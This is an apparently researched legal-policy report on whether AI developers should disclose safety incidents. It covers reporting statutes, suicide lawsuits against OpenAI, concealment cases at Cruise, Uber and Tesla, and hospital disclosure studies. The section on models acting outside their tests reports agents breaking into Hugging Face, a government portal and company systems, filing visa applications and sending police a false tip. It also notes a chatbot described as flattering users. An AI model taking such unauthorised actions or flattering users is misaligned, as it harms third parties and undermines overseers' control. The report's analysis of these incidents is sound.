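Congress, unlike the president, can override state law and bind every court in the country by passing a statute. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte drafted in July, would create a national duty to report. A frontier developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

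The bill's definition of an incident resembles California's but drops most of the requirements for harm. Losing control of a frontier model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, and so would the theft of its weights. Companies would therefore report many more events before anyone had a claim, and each report could later serve as proof that the company had notice.

Under Section 4 of the bill, which sets out the reporting duties, developers would submit reports confidentially to a new under secretary of commerce, who would have to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. But the section does not make the reports privileged or bar their use against the developer. It also does not mention the Freedom of Information Act, which could weaken the reports' confidentiality. A statute enacted since 2009 must specifically cite the relevant exemption in that act to exempt information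 from it. Without that citation, the Commerce Department would have to rely on the general exemption for commercial information and defend it report by report.

State attorneys general could opt in to receive the same reports. Those who did could sue for violations of the reporting rules, and the section does not stop them from using a report in a case under their own state's laws. Dozens of state offices might hold copies, each subject to its own state's public-records law.

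The bill's penalties would push companies to report quickly. A violation could cost up to $1 million, and each day it continued would count as a separate violation. A developer that reported ten days late could owe up to $10 million, compared with $1 million in California if a court treated the delay as one violation. The bill would give companies far more reason to report, but it would add little protection for their reports in private lawsuits.

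The bill had not become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares a revised version with two rival proposals and finds that none of the three would override stronger state laws. One rival, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Under such a rule, a company that reported an agent's break-in could come close to admitting liability, because it would be describing the kind of event it has to pay for.

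### The regimes side by side

No American measure now in force prevents an injured person from demanding the company's own copy of an incident report. In Europe, an injured person can ask a court to order its disclosure.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | When a company must report | Protection for the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Public-records exemption only |
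| New York, RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 | Within 72 hours | No immunity, privilege or use bar in private suits |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (most capable general-purpose models) | In force | Without undue delay | Authorities must keep confidential information secret; the voluntary code treats a report as no admission of wrongdoing |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | High-risk rules postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Usually within 15 days, sooner for deaths and critical infrastructure | Authorities must keep confidential information secret and consider self-reporting when they set fines |
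| Super Intelligence Force statement, 9 October | No legal force of its own | No deadline reported | None reported |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices, October | Voluntary | No legal duty | No power to create an immunity or a privilege |
| Presidential memorandum, 7 December | Agencies reviewing their policies | No duty; covers voluntary cybersecurity reports | Possible leniency from federal agencies |
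| FRONTIER Act, July text | Not law | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Limited access within the Commerce Department; no privilege or use bar in the reporting section |

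## What has happened to AI companies that disclosed failures, and to those that hid them?

The law gives incident reports little protection, so a company can best judge the consequences of disclosing by looking at what happened to other companies. AI developers have disclosed weaknesses in products already in use and reported models that escaped their test environments. The best-documented cases of concealment involve a robotaxi company, a ride-hailing company and a carmaker.

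### OpenAI's own statements in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents found the conversations when they searched his devices. On 26 August they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. The same day, OpenAI published a blog post about users in distress, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The company wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* reports that a spokesperson repeated this to reporters the next day.

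The post cannot have prompted a lawsuit that the family filed on the day it appeared. But the family's lawyers used it heavily when they rewrote their complaint that autumn. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, they rely on it for several claims:

- **Negligence.** OpenAI kept marketing ChatGPT as safe for teenagers although, "by its own admission", it knew the safeguards weakened in ordinary use.
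- **Failure to warn.** A reasonable company would have told users, families and regulators about the weakness.
- **Defective design.** Consumers expect a product's safety features to keep working while they use it normally.
- **Punitive damages.** OpenAI left the product on the market despite what it knew, which the lawyers call conscious disregard for the safety of vulnerable children.

OpenAI's post does not show when the company learned about the weakness, only that it did so "over time". If it learned in June 2025, the knowledge came too late to help Adam. His parents' lawyers therefore plead in the alternative that OpenAI found the problem either while testing GPT-4o, the model Adam used, before its release in May 2024, or in the following months. They will need internal records to show which. For now, the post is more useful for deciding what to request in discovery than for proving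 what OpenAI knew in April.

The plaintiffs' lawyers quote OpenAI's admission about long conversations against the company, but elsewhere in the complaint they call it a distraction from what they see as the real fault, a decision to drop a rule that ChatGPT must refuse to discuss self-harm. When a company explains a failure, plaintiffs can use that explanation against it and still argue for a different one.

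They quote other statements too, and each has an obvious answer:

| What OpenAI or Altman published | What the family's lawyers want it to prove | What OpenAI could reply |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for the model's behaviour from 2022, May 2024 and February 2025 | A safer rule existed, and OpenAI deliberately removed it | The later versions still told the model not to encourage self-harm and to suggest sources of help |
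| An admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" | The design flattered users, even in a crisis | The admission concerned an update released two weeks after Adam's death |
| Test results published with GPT-5 in August 2025, in which GPT-4o's score on self-harm instructions was 73.5% in long conversations, against 100% on single questions | OpenAI's earlier tests were inadequate and made the model look safer than it was | A better test in 2025 does not show that the 2024 test was careless |
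| Altman's estimate that about 1,500 people a week discuss suicide with ChatGPT and still die | OpenAI knows how large the danger is | He extrapolated from the general suicide rate and the number of users, after Adam's death |
| Documentation stating that a moderation tool detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy | OpenAI could have stepped in | The lawyers themselves allege that the tool gave Adam's last image a risk score of zero |

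Nearly all of this material comes from policy documents, test results, instructions for software developers and a television interview rather than from incident reports. OpenAI would have produced most of it even if it had never disclosed a failure. The guidelines may hurt OpenAI's defence most, because they clearly predate Adam's death and record a choice the company made. According to Ostrovsky (2025) in *TIME*, the amended complaint centred on the claim that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards in the months before he died.

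OpenAI designed a more realistic test, ran its old model through it and published the old model's poor score alongside the new model's. Safety researchers want companies to do this, but a lawyer advising the company might now suggest leaving the old model out of the comparison.

Announcing fixes did not help OpenAI much with the plaintiffs. After the family sued, the company introduced parental controls and appointed a council of experts on well-being. The family's lawyers call the controls superficial and point out that none of the council's eight members specialises in suicide prevention. Altman wrote in October 2025 that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax some restrictions, and the lawyers quoted this as evidence that the company was misleading the public.

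OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer to the suit, it said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use. The jury will probably give more weight to the conversations than to the blog post. The plaintiffs' lawyers allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm and never ended a conversation. If so, OpenAI's logs are better proof of notice than anything it has published.

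### How courts have ruled so far

Other families and users have brought similar suits, which take little work to write once lawyers have found a useful admission. Some use nearly the same words. The Raines' lawyers wrote that Adam's death "was not a glitch or unforeseen edge case". Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on behalf of Jacob Irwin, a user who survived, repeats that phrase with one word added.

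In February 2026 a California judge agreed to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court has since approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side against OpenAI and Microsoft (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Coordination makes each admission more consequential, because if the lead lawyers find out when OpenAI learned that its safeguards weaken, every plaintiff in the group can use the answer.

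Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and his estate blames ChatGPT for his suicide in a federal case. OpenAI wanted the federal court to leave the matter to the state courts, where a related case concerns his mother's death. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 because he doubted that the state case would resolve every issue, so the federal case is going ahead separately (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

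These rulings determine where and how the cases will proceed, but not whether OpenAI's statements prove that it knew of a danger in time. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reports that liability was still undecided in December 2026. The earlier Florida suit over a 14-year-old user of Character.AI got a little further. A federal judge let most of the claims continue in May 2025, but the company and Google agreed to settle with the family in January 2026, so no jury considered the companies' own statements.

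Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. In another, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. OpenAI's post about long conversations might help the parents of the 15-year-old. It would help the epilepsy plaintiffs only if they could show that the schedule resulted from the weakness described in the post and was not simply bad medical advice.

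The post may be even less useful in a Florida suit over a mass shooting at a university in April 2025. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The post's admission that safeguards can weaken does not show that OpenAI knew about the gunman's plan, though it could help show that this kind of failure was foreseeable.

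### Models that acted outside their tests

During 2026, several developers found that models being tested had reached real computer systems belonging to other people. Nobody reported an injury, so these incidents show what follows disclosure when no family is likely to sue over a death.

OpenAI was fairly open about its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face. It published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reports, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. OpenAI also notified the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

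OpenAI may not have owed the EU that notification. Fischer and Presta explain that the AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property, and the intrusion arguably caused none of these. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. OpenAI could therefore be held responsible for the quality of a report it may not have had to send. Still, the notification should not be blamed for the investigation. The AI Office would have heard about the intrusion anyway, because Hugging Face had described it, and the office objected that OpenAI had told it too little.

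OpenAI handled an intrusion in Australia worse. After discovering that an agent had breached a government portal for Medicare statistics, it waited a month before telling the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. The delay embarrassed OpenAI, although lawyers often advise companies to wait because a mistaken early account can embarrass them in court. Google waited longer after its Gemini model broke into three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Fischer and Presta report that it told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment.

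Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October 2026 that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications during testing. Aydogan reports that 19 dated from August and one from May, and that the department processed none of them. The next day Anthropic published an account of several incidents without naming the systems involved. The company told the White House task force that the activity had stopped, but the task force still warned all developers about delayed notification.

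Most of the delay that the Philadelphia police criticised came before Anthropic knew that its model had sent them a false tip. By Hoefer's dates, Anthropic told the police within a couple of weeks of detecting it, an interval that a company can defend fairly easily. The two months in which nobody noticed that a model had written to the police are harder to explain. If a similar message ever hurt someone, a plaintiff could allege that the company's monitoring was negligent.

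Fischer and Presta, writing on 30 November, mention the EU's investigation but no lawsuit or fine over any of these incidents. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public within three weeks of its report, so the criticism did not cut off its access to investors.

The law explains much of this leniency. The main US computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta point out that no one is clearly responsible when a model acts by itself. Most of the intrusions exposed no personal data, so law firms had no group of victims to represent. Hugging Face presumably spent money on its response, but many US courts do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses.

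That protection could weaken with each disclosure, because every published escape makes the next one easier to foresee, even for developers that disclosed nothing.

### Cruise and the missing sentence

US law seldom punishes a company merely for not disclosing a failure. Silence is illegal if a statute or regulation requires a report, or if omitting the failure makes the company's statements to the government false. The robotaxi company Cruise, then owned mostly by General Motors, got into trouble on both grounds.

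On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Federal rules required Cruise to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company's written reports described only the collision. In meetings with officials, employees tried to play a video of the whole event but did not mention the dragging aloud. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate found that a poor internet connection had interrupted the video in some meetings. The lawyers blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive anyone.

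California's Department of Motor Vehicles saw it differently. It suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, and within a month its chief executive resigned. Three sets of penalties followed:

- California's utilities regulator fined Cruise $112,500.
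- The federal highway safety agency imposed a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports.
- Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

The Justice Department used a **deferred prosecution agreement**, in which prosecutors file a charge but agree to drop it if the company meets their conditions, in this case over three years. The charge was under 18 U.S.C. § 1519, which forbids falsifying a record to impede a federal investigation and carries up to 20 years in prison for an individual. A related law, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, covers false statements to federal officials more generally. It also covers concealing a fact, but usually only if the person had a legal duty to disclose it.

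That distinction matters to a company that reports voluntarily. Calder had no duty to tell a federal agency about its dosing error. But suppose its two-page report had replaced the sentence about the January test with a statement that Calder first saw the error in March. The report would have been less useful to Ms Reyes, and sending it would have been a federal crime if someone at Calder knew the statement was false. Leaving out the January test would be harder to prosecute, because a prosecutor would have to show that the omission made the rest of the report misleading.

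### Uber's security chief

In November 2016, hackers told Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, that they had stolen data from the company. They had taken records of about 57 million passengers and drivers, including some 600,000 driver's licence numbers. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and Sullivan had testified to the agency about the company's security ten days before.

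Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its "bug bounty" programme, which rewards people who find security flaws and report them responsibly. The hackers signed confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Sullivan kept the breach from the lawyers dealing with the FTC. A new chief executive learned of it the following year, dismissed Sullivan and made the breach public in November 2017.

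In October 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing a federal agency proceeding by hiding the breach from the FTC during its investigation. It also convicted him of **misprision of a felony**, which means knowing about someone else's serious crime and actively concealing it. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine.

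The Ninth Circuit upheld both of Sullivan's convictions in March 2025. He had argued that the agreements with the hackers authorised their access to Uber's data, so there was no felony to conceal. The court rejected this argument because a company cannot authorise a hack after it has happened. Otherwise, any victim could erase a computer crime by paying the hacker and approving the access afterwards.

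Uber itself paid $148 million to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia. It avoided federal charges by admitting what had happened, and the Justice Department gave its new managers credit for investigating and disclosing the breach promptly once they knew about it. Disclosing the breach a year late therefore still helped the company, though it did not help Sullivan.

AI executives have more reason to worry about obstruction than about misprision. Obstruction requires an official proceeding, and the EU's inquiry into OpenAI shows how quickly an incident can lead to one, although the American statute covers only American agencies. Misprision fits less well because if a company's own agent breaks into someone's network, there may be no human hacker whose felony the company could hide. But if criminals steal a model's weights and the developer pays them to keep quiet, the case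 would look much like Uber's.

### The data Tesla said it did not have

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, turned on. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

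Within minutes of the crash at issue in *Benavides v. Tesla*, the car sent video and sensor data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. The police and then the plaintiffs wanted the data, and Tesla told the plaintiffs that it could not find any. In 2024 an expert for the plaintiffs recovered records from the car's computer showing that Tesla had received the upload, and Tesla then found the data. One of Tesla's lawyers called the company's handling of it clumsy but denied that anyone had hidden anything on purpose.

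In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese account of the appeal. The plaintiffs' case for punitive damages was mainly about how Tesla had designed and promoted Autopilot before the crash. But the jury also heard about the missing data. Tesla seems to have mislaid the best evidence of its own failure, which makes its claims of good faith less credible. Juries do not explain their awards, so nobody can tell how much the data dispute contributed to the $200 million.

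Tesla has appealed. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argue that Florida law sets that limit and that very large awards deter useful innovation. Three times Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $129 million, reducing the total from $243 million to about $172 million. If the court instead counts all the compensation the jury assessed, including McGee's share, the limit would be higher than the $200 million in punitive damages and would not reduce them.

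Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) also lets courts act when a party loses electronic data that it should have preserved for a lawsuit. The rule applies if the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep the data and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to make up for it. If the party meant to deprive the other side of the data, the judge can tell jurors to assume that the data was unfavourable to that party, or even decide the case against it. Those harshest measures did not fit *Benavides* because the plaintiffs eventually got their data. Other rules allow sanctions for withholding evidence that still exists.

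Another family has asked a Florida state court for a penalty of that kind. According to Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*, the parents of a 19-year-old woman allege that Tesla repeatedly refused to hand over records of tests on the underside of its cars. Their case does not involve Autopilot. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Tesla settled another suit, over an Autopilot death.

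The duty to preserve evidence is a particular problem for AI developers because they routinely overwrite the model versions, instructions and logs that could explain a failure. Once a company expects a lawsuit, a routine deletion can look like concealment. A company that has described the incident to a regulator can hardly claim later that it did not expect a lawsuit.

### Which losses came from the failure, and which from hiding it

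Cruise would have had to compensate the pedestrian even if it had been candid. Press reports put her settlement at between $8 million and $12 million. The federal penalties and the state fine, about $2.1 million in total, were for what Cruise told officials or left out. Losing the permits cost far more than the settlement or the penalties, but it is hard to tell how much of that loss was due to the misrepresentation, because California cited both the danger and the misrepresentation as reasons. The department learned of the dragging from another agency, received the full video on 13 October and suspended the permits 11 days later. A full account on 3 October might have only brought the suspension forward. It might also have made the suspension shorter, because officials would have had less reason to distrust the company's promises about repairs.

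Most of Uber's costs came from the cover-up. Uber would have faced some claims over the stolen data anyway, but the states' case was largely about its failure for a year to tell drivers that thieves had their licence numbers. Sullivan's convictions resulted entirely from the concealment. He had not caused the breach, and nobody prosecuted him over weaknesses in Uber's security.

In *Raine*, the death and the conversations gave the family a case before OpenAI published its post. If the post has any effect, it will be on the family's odds of winning and on any punitive damages. The statements about intrusions have led to some criticism, an apology and one investigation for the companies that made them. That mild outcome should not be credited to candour, since the incidents injured nobody and a company that hid them might have fared no worse.

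These comparisons also leave out most of the evidence, because they can't include companies that successfully hid a failure and so faced no penalties for it. Cruise, Uber and Tesla are known as concealment cases because state officials, a new chief executive and a hired expert found out. Constantin reports that developers admitted some of the 2026 breakouts only after independent researchers had discovered them.

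Publicized cases can make hiding a failure look more expensive than it is on average, because they leave out the companies that were never caught. Suppose 100 companies hide similar failures and five get caught, at a cost of $40 million each. The average cost of hiding across all 100 is then $2 million. If disclosing would have cost each company $3 million, hiding was cheaper on average. If ten got caught, the average would rise to $4 million and disclosing would have been cheaper. Which is cheaper therefore depends on the rate of discovery, which nobody knows for AI incidents. That rate may be rising, since outside evaluators, journalists and the companies that rogue agents break into can all now expose a failure.

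The disclosed cases are also a biased sample, because a company will more readily publish an incident that did no harm or that the victim is about to announce. Anthropic's visa applications came to nothing, and Hugging Face had its own account of the intrusion. The choice would be much harder for a developer that alone knew its model had badly hurt someone, and none of these companies is known to have faced it.

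The cases more strongly support a narrower conclusion about companies under investigation. Cruise and Sullivan incurred penalties that no lawsuit over the original failure could have produced, and in both cases an official inquiry was already under way when someone withheld the facts. A company deciding whether to volunteer a report can weigh the consequences. Once an agency has started asking questions, a misleading answer can lead to a criminal case against the person who gave it, where the company might otherwise have faced only a civil claim.

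## Does disclosure raise or lower the number and cost of claims?

A company deciding whether to disclose an AI incident has to estimate how likely it is to get caught if it conceals the incident, how much more it would pay if that happened, how likely a lawsuit is, and what credit it would get for coming forward. Researchers have measured some of these for hospitals, public companies and polluters.

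### Comparing the cost of disclosure with the cost of silence

A simple model of the choice has seven terms:

- **s** is the chance that someone sues once people know about the incident.
- **L** is what a lawsuit costs the company on average.
- **d** is the discount for prompt disclosure, written as the share of the loss that remains, so 0.8 means 20% off.
- **r** is the cost of preparing the report.
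- **m** is the multiplier for concealment, so 2 means that hiding the incident doubles the loss.
- **F** is the penalty for not reporting.
- **q** is the chance that the incident comes out anyway.

The expected costs are then:

**Disclosure = sLd + r**

**Silence = q(sLm + F)**

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a suit is 30% and that a suit costs $20 million. Prompt disclosure cuts the cost of a suit by 20%, but the report costs $0.5 million. Concealment, if discovered, doubles the cost of a suit and adds a $1 million penalty for not reporting. The expected cost of disclosure is 0.3 × $20 million × 0.8, plus $0.5 million, which is $5.3 million. The expected cost of silence is the chance of discovery multiplied by $13 million (0.3 × $20 million × 2, plus $1 million). Disclosure is therefore cheaper if the chance of discovery is above about 41%.

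The following table changes one assumption at a time. The figures are only illustrative, but they show which assumptions matter most.

| Assumption | Cost of disclosure | Cost of silence if the incident comes out | Disclosure is cheaper if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $5.3 million | $13 million | 41% |
| A safe harbour cuts the chance of a suit to 20%, for disclosers only | $3.7 million | $13 million | 28% |
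| Disclosure raises the chance of a suit to 45% | $7.7 million | $13 million | 59% |
| No discount for prompt disclosure | $6.5 million | $13 million | 50% |
| No penalty for not reporting | $5.3 million | $12 million | 44% |
| Concealment adds nothing to the loss from a suit | $5.3 million | $7 million | 76% |

A $1 million penalty, the most California can seek for a single violation, hardly affects the result because the lawsuit costs so much more. The multiplier for concealment affects it most. Cruise and Uber paid heavily for concealment, but both were already under official investigation, so their losses are a poor guide to what an ordinary company would pay.

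If a near miss hurt nobody and no law requires a report, the model gives no financial reason to disclose it, since disclosure still costs r and silence costs nothing. The model also leaves out later victims, who could use the report as proof of notice.

### How large a discount would make companies report?

Economists have studied a similar choice in public law enforcement. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models people who have caused harm and can report it or wait to see whether the authorities find out. In the model, people report if the penalty for reporting is no higher than the penalty for getting caught multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

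Suppose the fine for a chemical spill is $10 million and the authorities find one spill in five. A company that stays silent pays $2 million on average, so it will report if the fine for reporting is $2 million or slightly less. It has as much reason to prevent spills as before, because a spill still costs it $2 million on average. But the government no longer spends money investigating companies that report. Companies that dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known amount instead of risking a $10 million fine.

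The discount in this example is 80%. The lower the chance of detection, the larger the discount has to be. A 20% discount like the one in the AI example would do little if the chance of detection were 20%, because silence would then cost the AI company $2.6 million, about half the cost of disclosure. Kaplow and Shavell observed that real discounts are often modest even where offenders have a good chance of escaping punishment. They added that some people stay silent because they underestimate the penalty or the chance of getting caught, do not realise that they have broken a rule, or correctly believe that nobody will find out.

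Their analysis is about public enforcement, in which a government can announce the discount in advance. Nobody sets a discount for a private lawsuit, where the injured person decides whether to sue and a jury may decide how much to award. The model also assumes that disclosure doesn't change the chance of a suit, which studies of hospitals suggest is often wrong.

### The University of Michigan's hospitals

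Until July 2001, the University of Michigan Health System usually gave malpractice claims to defence lawyers. It then began investigating them itself. It admitted fault and offered compensation if it found an error, and otherwise explained its finding and fought the claim. By February 2003 it was also using these investigations to make care safer, and was looking into injuries that staff reported as well as those that patients complained about.

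*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) examined 1,131 claims that the health system received between July 1995 and September 2007. The first two rows below compare the period before July 2001 with the period after February 2003. The other rows compare claims from before and after July 2001.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 hospital stays and outpatient visits | 7.03 | 4.52 |
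| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 hospital stays and outpatient visits | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Share of closed claims that led to a payment | 50.5% | 42.8% |

Total liability costs fell by 59% relative to the health system's revenue, mostly because lawsuits became fewer and cheaper. Claims that never reached court also fell, but that decline was small enough to be due to chance. The overall fall is more impressive because the count of claims includes cases that began with the hospital's own disclosure.

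Internal incident reports from staff rose from 2,660 in the 2001 financial year to 15,650 in 2008, even though the risk that a report could lead to an admission of fault might have discouraged them.

The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that disclosure caused the savings. Michigan had limited malpractice suits in 1994, including by capping damages for pain and suffering, and insurers saw claims decline across the state from 2000 to 2007. The health system's actuaries had expected its claim rate to stay about the same, but the actual rate was more than 25% lower. That is some evidence that the programme worked, though a forecast is a weak substitute for a comparison with similar hospitals. Several of the study's authors also worked for the health system, one of them in its risk management department.

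Michigan had advantages that an AI company may lack. It employed nearly all of its doctors and owned the company that insured them, so it could admit fault without negotiating with an outside insurer. Ordinary liability policies often forbid the insured company from admitting liability or promising payment without the insurer's consent.

The lower share of paid claims also has more than one explanation. Patients may have believed the hospital when it denied an error, or safer care may have left fewer valid claims. Kachalia and colleagues acknowledged that the figure might raise concern that the hospital did not disclose every error.

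### Why a simulation predicted more claims

Before the Michigan results appeared, Studdert, Mello and colleagues modelled what would happen if hospitals routinely told patients about injuries (*Disclosure of medical injury to patients*, 2007). They concluded that predictions of fewer or cheaper claims were poorly supported, and thought the important question was how much litigation would increase.

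Most patients injured by negligence never sue, often because they do not know that anyone made a mistake. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which reviewed New York hospital records from 1984, found that fewer than 2% of these patients filed a claim. Disclosure may dissuade some patients who would have sued, but it also reveals the mistake to the far larger number who would not have sued.

Suppose hospitals negligently injure 1,000 patients, 20 of whom would sue without disclosure. If disclosure persuades half of those 20 not to sue but leads 5% of the other 980 to sue, it prevents 10 claims and adds 49, so the total rises from 20 to 59. The total would stay level or fall only if disclosure led about 1% or fewer of the 980 to sue.

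Calder's thirteen other patients are in the same position as this silent majority, unlike someone whose injury is obvious and who already blames the AI system.

### Apology laws

Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia have tried to reduce malpractice suits by making doctors' apologies inadmissible at trial. These laws exclude only the apology itself, so a patient who has heard one can still look for other evidence. Many protect only expressions of sympathy, so an admission of fault remains admissible.

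For *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) obtained records from a large national malpractice insurer. The records covered about 90% of the doctors in one specialty from 2004 to 2011 and included claims that ended without payment, which public data leave out. Their agreement with the insurer did not allow them to name the specialty.

The laws had no substantial effect on doctors who regularly performed surgery. For other doctors, the laws raised the chance of facing a lawsuit to almost one and a half times the national average and increased the average payment. McMichael and colleagues suggest that this is because surgical patients expect risks and are more likely to suspect an error if something goes wrong, while a patient whose doctor missed a diagnosis may first learn of the mistake from the apology.

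If disclosure had the same effect on an AI company, raising its chance of a suit from 30% to 45%, the model's threshold would rise from 41% to 59%. The comparison is loose because the study measured the effect of apology laws rather than of individual apologies, and a doctor in a state with such a law may never have apologised.

Earlier research by Ho and Liu was more favourable to the laws. The review *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* reports that they found malpractice payments were 13% (about $32,000) lower in states with an apology law. But they used a national database that contains only paid claims. If apologies prompt many patients with minor injuries to ask for modest sums, the average payment can fall while the total rises.

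McMichael and colleagues advise doctors against apologising outside a wider disclosure programme. They accept that hospital programmes have reported fewer suits and lower payments, but note that those programmes involved much more than apologies.

### Later studies of several hospitals

Two Massachusetts hospital systems adopted a programme like Michigan's. Mello, Kachalia and colleagues (2017), in *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism*, followed two academic medical centres and two community hospitals from 2013 to 2015. The programme handled 989 events in which care had harmed a patient, according to Stanford Health Policy's *In patient injury cases, revealing facts & offering apology*. Only 5% of these events led to a malpractice claim or lawsuit.

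The hospitals seldom paid, because 91% of the events did not meet the programme's conditions for compensation. The median payment was $75,000. Stanford's account compares this with a national median of about $225,000 in suits that patients won in 2015. The comparison is unfair because people rarely take a minor injury to trial, so the injuries in successful lawsuits tend to be worse than those in a hospital programme.

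The study's lead author, Michelle Mello, had helped write the pessimistic simulation ten years earlier. She and her colleagues concluded that such programmes will not raise liability costs "when hospitals adhere to their commitment to offer compensation proactively".

A follow-up study, *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018), added comparison hospitals. It found better trends in new claims and legal defence costs at some of the four hospitals with the program, no significant change in other outcomes, and no worse trends at any of them. The rate of new claims fell at the two community hospitals and one of the two academic centres but stayed flat at the comparison hospitals, according to *Study*, a trade press report from Fierce Healthcare.

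LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz (2023) dispute that result. In *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims*, they say they found three serious flaws in its statistics, and that two reviewers for the journal that published the original study agreed with them. According to a later rejoinder by LeCraw and colleagues, some of the original researchers replied that they had not intended a causal analysis. The Massachusetts figures therefore show that four hospitals could disclose errors without an obvious rise in costs, but they do not establish that disclosure lowered costs.

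Pennsylvania offers weaker evidence on mandatory disclosure. Since 2002, the state has required hospitals to tell patients about serious events in writing. *Breaking the Silence*, a study of nurses in Saudi Arabia that summarises American research, reports that the number of claims per 1,000 admissions did not change, but that claims over disclosed errors settled for much more than others. Severe injuries could explain the gap, since hospitals are more likely to have to disclose them and they cost more to settle.

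### What an offer of compensation adds

The favourable results come from hospitals that offered money, and the unfavourable ones from a simulation of disclosure and a study of laws that encourage apologies. No study has randomly assigned some patients to receive an offer and others only an explanation, so something other than the offer could explain the difference. But there are good reasons to think the offer matters.

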